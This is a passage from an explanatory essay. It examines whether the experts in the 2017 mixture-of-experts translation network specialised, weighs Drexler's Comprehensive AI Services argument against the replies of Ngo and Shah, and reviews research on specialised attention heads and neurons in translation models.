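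It is harder to say how much of the difference came from the experts, because the number and width of the LSTM layers had also changed. Shazeer and colleagues made a better comparison by training versions of the new network with 32, 512 and 2,048 experts per layer, all with the same amount of computation per position. Perplexity kept improving up to 2,048 experts.

"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" also reports tighter controls on networks that predict English text. The networks compared all did between 8 and 9 million operations per token.

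| Design | Perplexity after ten passes through the data |
|---|---|
| One large expert, always active | 46.1 |
| 4 experts, all always active | 45.0 |
| 32 experts, 4 active per token | 39.7 |
| 256 experts, 4 active per token | 35.7 |
| 4,096 experts, 4 active per token | 34.1 |

Dividing a block of fixed size into four experts hardly helped. Nearly all the gain came from adding more experts and letting each token use only some of them. On a larger collection of 100 billion words, the gains continued up to 65,536 experts, but results were slightly worse at 131,072.

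Shazeer and colleagues also trained one network on twelve language pairs at once, with 512 larger experts per layer and two active per position. Its perplexity was 19% lower than that of a GNMT network trained on the same mixture, and its BLEU score was higher on 11 of the 12 pairs. They attribute the exception, English to Korean, to overtraining on a small number of examples. The network also beat GNMT networks trained on a single pair for eight of the pairs, including all six with English as the target language. Shazeer and colleagues published no analysis of whether its experts had divided the work by language.

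These results are good evidence that having many experts improves translation, but not that the experts specialise in any recognisable way. Even assigning each word to an expert at random, as in the earlier worked example, might improve the network, because each expert would see only a few words and could use its two million parameters to store how to translate them. Fedus and colleagues describe similar networks, which assign tokens to experts by a fixed random rule and perform about as well as networks with learned routing. They also mention a method that reportedly gained 2 BLEU points over standard designs, even though it picks two experts at random for every input and so prevents any expert from specialising in a kind of input.

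### Even use of the experts

Shazeer and colleagues added two terms to the error that training minimises, to stop the router from concentrating work on a few experts.

One term concerns importance. The importance of an expert is the sum of the weights that the router gives it over a batch of tokens. The importance loss is

w × (standard deviation of the importances / their mean)²

where w is a number that the designer sets. If four experts have importances of 70, 20, 5 and 5, the squared ratio is 1.14, and with w at 0.1 the loss adds 0.114 to the error. If each has 25, it adds nothing.

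Equal importance does not guarantee equal work. An expert that receives ten tokens with a weight of 0.8 has an importance of 8, and so does one that receives forty tokens with a weight of 0.2, but the latter needs four times the computation. Since the experts sit on different processors, this can exhaust a processor's memory. The other term therefore concerns load, the number of tokens each expert receives. A count of tokens jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no slope for training to follow. Shazeer and colleagues replaced it with a probability: how likely is this expert to make the top k if the noise on its own score is drawn again? For an expert with score sᵢ, the answer is

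Φ((sᵢ − the k-th highest noisy score among the other experts) / size of the noise)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a bell-shaped random variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below a. In the earlier example with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and noise of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.93, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.02, where a plain count would give 1, 1, 0 and 0. Adding these up over the batch gives a smooth estimate of each expert's load, and the load loss has the same form as the importance loss.

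The earlier figures for training with and without balancing come from the 256-expert language model in the table above. Shazeer and colleagues did not repeat this ablation on translation. The full results show the effect of each loss at different strengths.

| Importance loss, w | Load loss, w | Perplexity | Load of busiest expert, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
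| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

With four of 256 experts active per token, the average expert handles 1.6% of tokens. In the network without balancing, the busiest one therefore handled about 28%. The standard deviation of the loads was about three times their mean, as it would be if about 25 experts handled equal shares of the tokens and the other 231 handled none. A balanced network with only 32 experts reached a perplexity of 39.7, almost the same as the unbalanced network's 39.8 with 256. This suggests that the balancing losses helped simply by putting idle experts to use.

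The strength of the load balancing hardly affected perplexity, but the method of balancing may still affect what the experts specialise in. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports that in later networks, balancing the load over a whole batch instead of within small portions of it improves performance and makes the specialisation easier to interpret.

The single-pair translation networks used a stricter rule. Because of a peculiarity of the computing infrastructure at the time, they ran faster if every expert received exactly the same number of inputs. So Shazeer and colleagues reversed the selection. Instead of each position getting its k best experts, each expert got the m positions in the batch for which its weight was highest, with

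m = k × (positions in the batch) / (number of experts)

For k = 4 and 2,048 experts, each expert processes one in every 512 positions. A position for which many experts have high weights can get more than four experts, while others get fewer. The paper describes the network as using "exactly 4" experts per position, but under this rule four is only the average. The rule also makes a position's experts depend on the rest of the batch, which is a problem when the finished network has to translate a single sentence. Training therefore also fitted a threshold for each expert, and in use an expert processes any position for which its weight exceeds that threshold.

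As in AlexNet, hardware limits forced the designers to divide the network, but training determined what each part handled. The designers also made the network use its experts evenly.

*Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (Bengio, Bacon and colleagues, 2015) describes the earlier design that also rewarded varied choices. Its networks learned to switch blocks of units on and off for each input, and the extra loss favoured blocks whose probability of being on varied widely between inputs. This only slightly affected accuracy but sped up training considerably. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router's weights diversified without such a loss, but they give no figures.

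How much this observation shows depends on the routing rule. With noisy top-k routing, the router could have left all the scores equal and let noise determine which experts were selected. Training started this way, because Shazeer and colleagues set all the router's weights to zero to keep the initial load even. The weights then diversified, which means that the router learned to treat inputs differently. Under the stricter rule, each expert processes one position in 512 whatever the router learns, so its selections would vary just as much from input to input if the assignment were random. The absence of a diversity loss is therefore no evidence that the translation experts divided the text in a meaningful way.

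### Three experts

The paper's evidence on how the experts divided the work is one table in an appendix. For the English–French network, Shazeer and colleagues sorted the positions in a training batch by the weight that the encoder's router gave to a particular expert, then printed the words around the top ten positions. They did this for three experts, numbers 381, 752 and 2004.

| Expert | Examples from its top ten | Apparent theme |
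|---|---|---|
| 381 | researchers, innovation, technological innovations, scientist | Innovation and research |
| 752 | "plays a central", "assume a leadership", "played a vital" | "a" before an object denoting a leading role |
| 2004 | rapidly, swiftly, fastest, quick | Speed |

From this they conclude that the experts "become highly specialized by syntax and/or semantics".

The list for expert 752 is the most informative. The word "a" occurs in all kinds of sentences, but here it nearly always follows a verb and precedes a word such as "central", "critical" or "leading". Ten positions chosen without regard to context would be very unlikely to show this pattern, so the router's choice depended on the surrounding phrase as well as the word itself. The LSTM layers below had already encoded that phrase in the hidden state.

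On a closer look, the themes fit less well. Expert 752's list also includes "provides a legislative" and "established a reconciliation", which have nothing to do with leading roles. Expert 2004's includes "static", "recurrent" and "volatile", as in volatile organic compounds. All ten examples fit if the theme is widened from speed to the way things change over time, but the list is a weak test of a label that can be widened to fit whatever is on it.

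Even people close to the work describe the experts differently. Shazeer and colleagues say the network uses expert 752 when "a" introduces the direct object in a verb phrase indicating importance or leadership. Fedus and colleagues, whose co-author Jeff Dean also worked on the 2017 paper, say only that this expert processed the article "a". Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the rule of equal shares, which gives each expert about one position in 512. In ordinary English text, roughly one word in fifty is "a", about ten times as many as one expert could take. But phrases like "plays a central role" are surely much rarer than one position in 512, so expert 752 must have mostly processed something else.

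The table cannot show what that was, because it contains only the top of each ranking. A full batch on 64 processors contained about a million words. Each encoder expert processed between 1,000 and 2,000 positions per batch, depending on whether this figure includes the French side, so ten examples are at most 1% of them. The table also omits the weights, so it is unclear whether expert 752 dominated the output at these positions or was one of four roughly equal contributors.

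The inputs that rank highest for a neuron or an expert can be misleading about what it responds to. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found this in BERT, a language model without experts. In one collection of sentences, those that most strongly activated a certain neuron suggested that it responded to song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested yet another meaning. Many other neurons behaved the same way. Shazeer and colleagues looked at one batch from one collection of texts, so the top inputs for their experts could be misleading too.

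A baseline would help to rule this out. The router's score for an expert measures how far the hidden state points in a certain direction. If the lower layers place words with related meanings close together, the words furthest along even a random direction may be related. Comparing the experts' top-ten lists with lists for a few hundred random directions would show whether the experts' lists are any more coherent. Another check would be to count how often an expert's theme appears among the other experts. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) does this for a language model. Of the patterns it found for one expert, 86.7% concerned programming in Java. Each theme it tested this way accounted for only 1.9% to 6.7% of the patterns from the other 127 experts. There is no comparable figure for innovation, leading roles or speed in the translation network.

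The choice of experts is another weak point. Shazeer and colleagues present "a few" of the encoder's 2,048 experts and give no criterion for choosing them. If they picked the clearest cases, as would be natural for an illustration, the other 2,045 may look quite different. The table also leaves out the decoder, which has its own 2,048 experts. This may matter because Fedus and colleagues report that the analysis of ST-MoE, a later encoder–decoder network, found clearer specialisation in the encoder than in the decoder. The number of experts may also matter. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) suggests that later studies found little division by meaning partly because their networks had only 8 to 32 experts, a limitation that does not apply here.

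*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that looking only at a neuron's strongest inputs encourages researchers to assume that the neuron handles a clearly bounded part of the task. The same caution applies to experts. One could test whether the network relied on expert 752 for leading roles by switching it off, letting the next-best expert take its tokens, and checking whether translations of "plays a central role" get worse while translations of "buys a house" stay the same. Shazeer and colleagues did no such ablation. Their table is evidence of routing specialisation only for the top-ranked inputs of three experts, and it is not evidence of functional specialisation.

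The analysis also covered only one training run. A second run might again produce an expert that handles the word "a" before mentions of leading roles, or it might divide the text differently. The first outcome would resemble AlexNet, whose colour filters gathered on one processor in every run.

The word lists may also make experts look less specialised than they are. Fedus and colleagues call the 2017 analysis "preliminary" and point out a general weakness of judging experts by the words they receive. The hidden state also contains information about the context, so an expert may respond to something that a list of words does not show. For example, "the generation of" may look like a mistake among expert 381's innovation words only because the rest of its sentence is missing.

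## The 2019 argument from translation experts to AI systems in general

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford to challenge a common picture of advanced AI, in which one very capable agent pursues its own goals. He expected AI to develop instead as a growing collection of services that could together do any task people can do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who published a summary of the report in January 2019, describes a service as doing a particular task within set limits on its results, resources and time. Most of the report is not about translation, but Drexler discusses the translation network in section 38, where he argues that broadly capable systems coordinate narrower ones.

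### From pin factories to neural networks

Drexler starts by observing that organisations can do things no individual can, because their members have different knowledge and do different work. Adam Smith made this point about making pins. People specialise partly because they learn slowly, so we can infer little about AI from this point alone. Drexler acknowledges this, so he needs a reason that would also apply to machines.

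Drexler argues that organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend little on one another, so different people can learn them in parallel. The daily work in these fields also falls into separate clusters. The manager of a chemical plant has to coordinate all four, but needs only a small part of what each specialist knows. Drexler therefore sees little benefit in merging the four jobs, even for a system without human limits. He thinks a single opaque system trained to do all four would reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

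How loosely such blocks are connected may depend on whether the learner is a person or a network. Drexler himself reports as surprising that when Google trained its GNMT translation network on twelve language pairs without adding parameters, it came "reasonably close" to the best networks trained on a single pair. The network represented sentences with the same meaning by similar vectors, whatever their language. A person has to learn each language more or less separately, but a network can apparently reuse much of what it learns across languages.

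Drexler adds that AI systems were then specialised, and that generality was "a challenge, not a default". He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. This view was reasonable in January 2019, but it has held up worse than any other part of the argument.

### What the translation network adds

The translation network is Drexler's best answer to the objection that AI systems were narrow only because people had built them for narrow purposes. Although translating a sentence looks like a single task, he describes a "managerial component", the router, that delegates fragments of sentences to experts that start out alike and come to specialise. He infers that the incentives to specialise and delegate "can only grow" as tasks become wider and less tightly coupled. On this view, people should picture a broadly capable AI system as a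 set of coordinated specialists. Treating it as an undifferentiated black box is sometimes a useful simplification, like treating the Earth as a point mass when calculating orbits, but both simplifications leave out most of what matters for other purposes.

The 2017 evidence that the experts specialised is thin, as it consists of word lists for three of them. Even if all of them had specialised, the inference about incentives would not follow, because the balancing rule made the network spread its work over all its experts whether or not specialising was useful. To test Drexler's inference, one could train networks on narrow and wide material, without requiring them to use all their experts, and compare how far they divide the work. Shazeer and colleagues' network for twelve language pairs would have been a natural place to start.

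The word "managerial" also overstates the router's role. The router only picks the experts with the highest scores, whereas a manager can explain a job, inspect the result and send it back.

Drexler also writes, incorrectly, that the experts enabled "1000x improvements in model capacity" in the translation system. Shazeer and colleagues did claim a gain of more than a thousandfold, but their largest layer, with 137 billion parameters, belonged to a language model. The translation network had only about 31 times as many parameters as GNMT. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler gives a range of 100 to 1,000 for applications such as translation, and even the lower figure is about three times too high. The error hardly affects his argument, because a parameter count doesn't show how the parts of a network divide their work.

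### Soft boundaries

In section 21, Drexler imagines training some modules on chemistry, some on history and some on mathematics. He expects a module that translates chemistry textbooks to benefit from models trained on mathematics, and one that deals with the history of chemistry to benefit from models of both chemistry and history. The best partition would therefore be "soft", and designers would choose it for efficiency and effectiveness, not to restrict what any part can do. This view is more cautious than the one in section 38, where blocks of knowledge have little to do with one another.

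The soft boundaries between experts also limit what experts could contribute to safety. Drexler thinks that dividing a broad task among components with restricted abilities could make AI safer, but soft boundaries do not restrict abilities. For translation, he relies on a different limit, which is that the system only turns one text into another, however much it knows about the world. That limit applies to the whole network and would be the same if the network had no experts.

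Drexler sees a hierarchy in the network too, treating each group of experts as a higher-order expert. He suggests that such hierarchies could in principle learn history, molecular biology and mathematics as well as grammar and idiom. He is describing what future systems might do, not a finding about the 2017 network. The network's designers introduced the groups to save computation, and their word lists describe only individual experts.

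### From experts to services

Section 39 gives a better reason for treating experts and services alike. Both require a way to match a task to something that can perform it, and Drexler points out that comparing vectors can do this at very different scales. The router compares the hidden state with a vector of weights for each expert. The online retailer Alibaba recommends products similarly, by searching billions of items for vectors close to the one that represents the customer's request. Drexler proposes assigning vectors to tasks and to whole AI services, so that a system could look up the right service for each request. He thinks this view applies equally to services that develop inside one system and services that people develop independently.

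Alibaba's product search resembles expert routing in that both involve selection. But the products exist before anyone searches for them, while an expert has no function until the router starts sending it tokens. The router and the expert then learn from the same error.

Developers of a service that turns speech into text can check its output against human transcripts. They can also replace the service with a better one without changing the translation service that reads the text, because both use ordinary written language. In contrast, an expert in the 2017 network only turns one vector into another. Developers have no human transcript to compare the result with, and no specification of what each number should mean.

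To see why this makes experts hard to exchange, suppose someone swaps the first and second numbers of the hidden state throughout a network and rearranges all the weights to match. The translations stay exactly the same, but an expert moved from the original network into the altered one would receive those two numbers in the wrong order. Two networks trained from different random starts can differ in this way and in much more complicated ones, because training rewards only good translations, not any particular code for the hidden state.

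Much of the safety case for services depends on clearly defined interfaces, which experts lack. According to Shah, services communicate through clearly defined channels, so people can work out what a service could know from its inputs. They can also supply an ability from outside during training so that the service doesn't develop its own. An expert's input is a hidden state that may contain anything the earlier layers have encoded, and the network's designers can't read off what it contains.

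By Shah's definition, the whole translation network is the service. Its experts are an example of how work might be divided within a service, so they don't settle whether a broadly capable system should consist of many services. A single network trained to do everything, the kind of system Drexler doubted, could also contain experts.

### The replies of 2019

The AI researcher Richard Ngo came close to this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. He argued that many complex tasks don't split easily into subtasks. His example was the essay itself, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He formed that impression through reading and conversation, and it kept changing as he wrote. He did not see how several services could share the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it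 would interact with one that wrote essays.

Ngo objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, but he stressed that he was not arguing against modular AI. He expected modules that learned their own roles and connections to do much better, because people don't know enough about how the best cognitive structures work to design them. But Drexler's model needs each service to perform a specific, known task. Without that condition, Ngo wrote, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and combining them could be unsafe in all the usual ways.

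By this criterion, the translation experts resemble lobes more than services. Nobody assigned them their roles, and people close to the work have given different descriptions of what expert 752 did. Drexler's example of a spontaneous division of labour therefore fits Ngo's prediction at least as well as it fits Drexler's.

Ngo also doubted that the blocks of knowledge were as separate as Drexler thought. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to merge them. GNMT's success with twelve language pairs is a small example of such sharing, though translating from one language is much more like translating from another than chemistry is like customer relations.

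Shah agreed that assemblies of services would come first, since structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computation. But he expected systems trained end to end (as a whole, on the final objective) to overtake them on most tasks once there was enough computation, data and model capacity. He argued that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be happening in robotics. One of his examples was Google Translate, where neural networks had replaced more specialised systems that analysed a sentence's grammar before translating it. Drexler could also cite machine translation to support his view, by pointing to the experts inside a network.

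In the report, Drexler had tried to answer the argument from end-to-end training. According to Shah's summary of section 17, most complex tasks contain subtasks that interact little, so splitting them among services makes the system more efficient and more general. End-to-end training can still produce each service. In emails that Shah published in part, Drexler added that the supposed advantages of a unified agent come from an "illusion of simplicity", because putting the machinery into an opaque box hides its complexity without removing it.

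That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a unified system would be simple, but it doesn't answer Shah. Under Shah's argument, a jointly trained system can be as complicated as an assembly of services and still work better, because training can adjust every part to all the others. How much this helps depends on how strongly the tasks interact. If nothing about customer relations helps with organic chemistry, training the two together gains little. A commenter under Shah's summary suggested measuring the interaction by connecting the internal layers of a network that plays a video game to those of one that translates Greek, and seeing how strong the connections become during training. The 2019 exchange included no such measurement, and much of it relied on intuitions about how separable tasks are.

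Another commenter questioned whether one had to choose between the two kinds of system, since separately useful services can also learn together. For example, a text classifier, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation program might all use the same language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed, but he thought the shared representation would become steadily more specialised to these services and harder for people to interpret. The services would keep their separate tasks, but their connections would come to resemble those between experts and the rest of a network.

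### Language models and the revised argument

Within a few years, general language models had weakened the claim that AI systems are specialised by default. In 2023 Drexler conceded that he had envisioned a specialised system for each service, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a unified system would be more complex than a collection of services. He also concluded that general abilities make specialists easier to produce, because developers can adapt one general model to many focused roles through further training or instructions.

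*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), makes a related criticism. It argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, though the critique allows that Drexler may not have intended this. A commenter on the post goes further and argues that the trend is towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, citing GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as an example.

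Drexler still defended the conclusion of section 38, but with different evidence. He granted that a single language model has diverse abilities, but noted that practical applications increasingly combined language models with other models and tools. He thought it very likely that leading general-purpose systems would use several models even for tasks centred on language. Such combinations are better evidence for coordinated services than the translation experts were, because developers can build, test and replace each model separately.

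Shah expected people to use structured assemblies for the hardest tasks of the day, then replace them with integrated systems as computation, data and model capacity grew, while new assemblies took on still harder tasks. A snapshot that shows many models working together fits both this prediction and the opposing one, so it does not settle the dispute. Settling it would require following particular tasks over time to see whether a single model takes over work that once needed several.

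The division of labour among experts inside a model can vary independently of the division among an application's components, so counting the experts would not show how the application is divided. Suppose an application combines a search engine, a program that runs code, and a language model that contains experts. If its developers replace the language model with an equally capable dense one, which has no experts, the application still consists of three separate components that exchange text.

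## Specialised attention heads and neurons in translation networks without experts

A dense network has no experts and no router, but training may still lead its parts to do different work. If so, the division of labour among experts in the 2017 translation network would be one case of a more general pattern. Attention heads are the obvious parts to examine. They belong to the transformer, a network design from 2017 that soon became standard for translation. Researchers have studied heads more thoroughly than Shazeer and colleagues studied their experts, by switching heads off as well as observing them.

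### What an attention head does

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token i it computes a query vector qᵢ, and for every token j in the sentence a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, each by multiplying a hidden state by a trained matrix. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / [exp(qᵢ·k₁/√d) + … + exp(qᵢ·kₙ/√d)]

where d is the length of the key vector. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ. Suppose that for "sleeps" in "the cat sleeps", the scores qᵢ·kⱼ/√d are 0, 2 and 1. The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the output for "sleeps" consists mostly of information about "cat", which could help the network choose a singular verb.

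Each layer has several attention heads of the same design and combines their outputs with a trained matrix. The attention weights determine which tokens a head draws on, but every head processes every token. Heads therefore don't compete for inputs as experts do, and no balancing rule ensures that all of them are used. The designer still fixes the number of heads and gives each its own parameters. Heads can therefore show whether training gives existing components different work without a router, but not whether it would create separate components.

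### Position, syntax and rare words

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained transformers to translate from English into Russian, German and French. Each encoder had six layers of eight heads, 48 in total. To decide which heads to examine, they traced the score of the network's preferred output token back through the layers and calculated how much of it came from each head. In every layer a few heads contributed much more than the others, and among these they identified three roles:

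- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position, in practice the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head gives its largest weight to a grammatically related word, such as the subject of a verb. It has to do so at least 10% more often than a simple rule that always picks the most common relative position for that relation.
- A rare-word head gives its largest weight to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. Every network had one in the first layer, where it was by far the most important head.

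The table compares the best head for some relations with the positional rule in two English–Russian networks. One was trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, and the other on subtitles. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the largest weight fell on the right word.

| Relation | WMT, best head | WMT, rule | Subtitles, best head | Subtitles, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
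| Verb to its subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Verb to its object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Adjective to its noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adverb to its verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

The evidence for specialisation is most convincing for the object heads. On adjectives, a head that always attends to the next word would do nearly as well as the specialised heads. The subject heads were much more accurate in the subtitle network. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because 53% of cases in the subtitles are in the first or second person, against 9% in WMT, so the network has to use the subject more often to get the verb right. They did not test this explanation, and the subtitle network also had more than twice as much training data.

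### Removing heads

So far this evidence is correlational, like a routing table. To find out which heads the network needed, Voita and colleagues pruned it in the course of further training:

1. They took a fully trained network and multiplied the output of each head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1.
2. They made each gate random, with some probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, because a plain count of open gates has no slope for training to follow.
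3. They continued training on the translation error plus λ times the expected number of open gates, where λ is a number that they set.
4. The gates settled almost entirely open or almost entirely closed, and they discarded the heads whose gates had closed.

Pruning keeps a head, roughly, if removing it would raise the translation error by more than λ. When only the encoder was pruned, the decoder's parameters were held fixed so that the decoder couldn't compensate for the missing heads.

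Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15 on WMT, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 on subtitles. Pruning removed the heads with identifiable roles last. A network with 17 heads left still had all the roles, but as the number fell further, some roles moved to other heads. Positional heads, for example, began to track grammatical relations as well.

Voita and colleagues also pruned heads from all three kinds of attention in the WMT network: within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch with the same small numbers of heads. The full network had 144 heads and scored 29.6 BLEU. The table shows how many BLEU points lower the smaller networks scored.

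| Heads in total | Of these, within the encoder | Shortfall after pruning | Shortfall when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 14 | none | 0.13 |
| 58 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 36 | 8 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| 26 | 5 | 0.70 | 1.19 |

Surplus heads apparently help during training even if the finished network hardly needs them.

Pruning is an intervention, but Voita and colleagues measured its effect only on overall translation quality. The results show that the heads with recognisable roles matter more than the rest. They are not yet evidence of functional specialisation, because the study did not check whether removing a subject head mainly caused agreement errors. The encoder also kept learning during pruning, so the surviving heads may no longer have been doing quite what they did before.

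### Redundancy

In the same month, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) reported the effects of removing heads, without retraining, from a larger English–French transformer with 16 heads in each layer. Removing a single encoder head changed BLEU significantly in only 8 of 96 cases, and in half of those the score went up. For most layers, one well-chosen head was enough. The main exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered BLEU by 13.6 points.

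Removing many heads together did much more harm than removing them individually. When Michel and colleagues removed heads throughout the network, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% before quality fell sharply. Voita and colleagues had been able to remove 79% of the encoder heads, probably in large part because they let the rest of the encoder adapt.

Redundancy makes it hard to interpret the removal of a single head. Suppose two heads both carry information about the subject to the verb, and either one is enough for correct agreement. Testing them one at a time would suggest that neither is needed, even though removing both would ruin agreement. Such redundancy is plausible, since several heads in the networks of Voita and colleagues tracked the same grammatical relation.

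Redundancy also means that not every head has its own job, though the heads that are needed can still specialise. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model of attention in which the inputs contain a known number of hidden features. With H heads and F features, it reports that about H − F heads could be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one per feature. Similarly, the competing networks of 1991 ended up using at most three experts on vowels.

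Heads seem to become unequal in importance during training. Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning at different stages of training a smaller German–English network. After one or two passes through the data, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass onwards, the network kept 85–90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

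### Single neurons

The designer also separates heads from one another, but a hidden state is an undivided list of numbers, each the activation of one neuron. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (2016), Shi, Knight and Yuret studied how a translation network determines when to stop. They found a group of neurons whose activations tracked the length of the text. Their evidence was correlational, because they did not change the activations.

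In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 LSTM networks: three to translate English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three to reproduce the English. The last layer of each encoder had 500 neurons. They guessed that important neurons would reappear in separately trained networks, so they ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network.

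Intervening on the neurons supported the guess. Setting the top 50 neurons of an English–Spanish network to zero lowered its score by 15 to 20 BLEU points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Many of the top neurons correlated with simple properties of the text. Position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variation in one neuron, and the identity of the current word for 94% in another. Others responded to parentheses, dates or verb tense.

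The tense neuron, from an English–Arabic network, was mostly positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, including irregular ones such as "held". The most similar neurons in the French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese networks had correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 with it (ignoring sign, which is arbitrary). In the networks that reproduced English, the highest correlation was only 0.33, perhaps because a network can copy a verb without knowing its tense. The task therefore seems to influence which neurons appear. This is better evidence about the cause of specialisation than most studies of experts offer.

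Bau and colleagues then tried to control translations by changing activations. They turned a past tense into a present one in 67% of cases by setting a single neuron to a chosen value, which lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. The reverse worked in 49%. They could change number (singular or plural) in at most 37% of cases and gender in 21%, even with five neurons, and concluded that the network spreads these properties more widely than tense.

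This is strong evidence that the tense neuron affects tense. It doesn't show that the neuron does nothing else, or that the network would lose tense without it. Single neurons may also be the wrong unit to study. Bau and colleagues looked for shared directions in the hidden state, which combine many neurons, and found that erasing just five of them lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points.

### The same heads for different languages

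A network that translates several languages could have some heads dedicated to each one, as later designs with language-specific experts do on purpose. Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, looked for such heads in a transformer that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. They first compared the patterns of attention weights, which is a correlational test, and found that the same heads stood out for all five languages.

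They also removed heads one at a time without retraining, each time choosing the head whose removal did the least damage. They could remove about 30% of the heads with almost no loss, and again the important heads were the same across languages, with a few exceptions. Removing one head that connects the decoder to the encoder lowered the score by up to 0.5 BLEU for the other languages but raised it by 0.03 for Korean. One encoder head was very important for Korean but unimportant for Spanish.

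Kim and colleagues' result fits a division by kind of processing better than a division by language. But four of their five source languages are related European languages, and the target was always English. A network that translates into several languages might well divide its work differently.

### Heads that language models use for translation

General language models can translate even though they aren't trained only for that. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, studied the attention heads involved, mainly in Llama-2-7B, with prompts that ask for the translation of a single word. They made an altered copy of each prompt, for example by replacing the name of the target language with the word "Nothing". They then recorded a head's activation on the altered prompt, inserted it into the run on the original prompt, and measured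 how far the score of the correct word fell.

Fewer than 5% of the heads had an effect of more than 1%. Disabling the most important ones sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than about 2%. The important heads overlapped by more than 60% between directions that share a source or target language, which agrees with the result of Kim and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues sorted the heads into those that focus on the source word, on cues such as the language name, and on neighbouring tokens. This sorting is correlational because it is based on where the heads attend, whereas the evidence that the heads matter comes from disabling them.

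They also trained selected heads further on translations and left the rest of the network unchanged. This table compares BLEU for three of the directions they tested. For Czech, they used the heads they had found for English to Chinese.

| Trained part | Chinese to English | English to German | English to Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Whole network | 20.4 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
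| Selected parts | 21.3 | 27.6 | 20.8 |
| Random parts of equal size | 16.9 | 22.7 | 15.8 |

The selected parts did about as well as the whole network. For Chinese to English, 64 heads were enough. But random parts achieved about two-thirds of the same gain for German and 70% for Czech. Training can evidently improve translation using heads that had no special importance for it, so this experiment is weaker evidence for specialisation than the ablation.

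### Choosing the language and preserving the meaning

Whole sentences are a more realistic test than single words. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) divided sentence translation into writing in the right language and preserving the meaning. They gave language models five example translations and a new sentence, without any instruction. They then obscured either the target language, by translating the examples into a mixture of languages, or the need to preserve meaning, by replacing the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. For each alteration, they looked for attention heads whose activations from the unaltered prompt restored the correct output.

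Under 1% of heads had a marked effect. "Language heads" restored the target language and "translation heads" restored the meaning. The two groups were largely separate, though the separation was far from complete. The top 5% of each had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of heads they share divided by the number that are in at least one group. In a network with 1,000 heads, two groups of 50 with this index would share 11 or 12 heads, while two random groups would share only two or three.

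Lasnier and colleagues then added the average outputs of about 1% of each group to the hidden state, which made Gemma-3-12B translate about as well without any instruction as it did with one. Adding only one group's outputs did not work. When they switched off 1% of the language heads during translation from English, the network mixed several languages in the same sentence. Switching off translation heads made it repeat the source and translate poorly. During translation into English, the network kept writing English whichever group they switched off, but switching off translation heads badly damaged quality.

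This comes closer to a double dissociation than anything published about the 2017 experts. It falls short because text that switches between languages also scores badly for meaning, so the experiment can't show how much meaning survived the loss of the language heads. The experimenters also chose the two subtasks, as Rueckl and colleagues did with "what" and "where" in 1989, although here the subtasks weren't labelled during training.

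Some evidence also suggests modularity. Average outputs of translation heads from one language pair worked about as well for other pairs, with exceptions such as Wolof, which the models handle poorly. This is a kind of reuse, but only within a single network.

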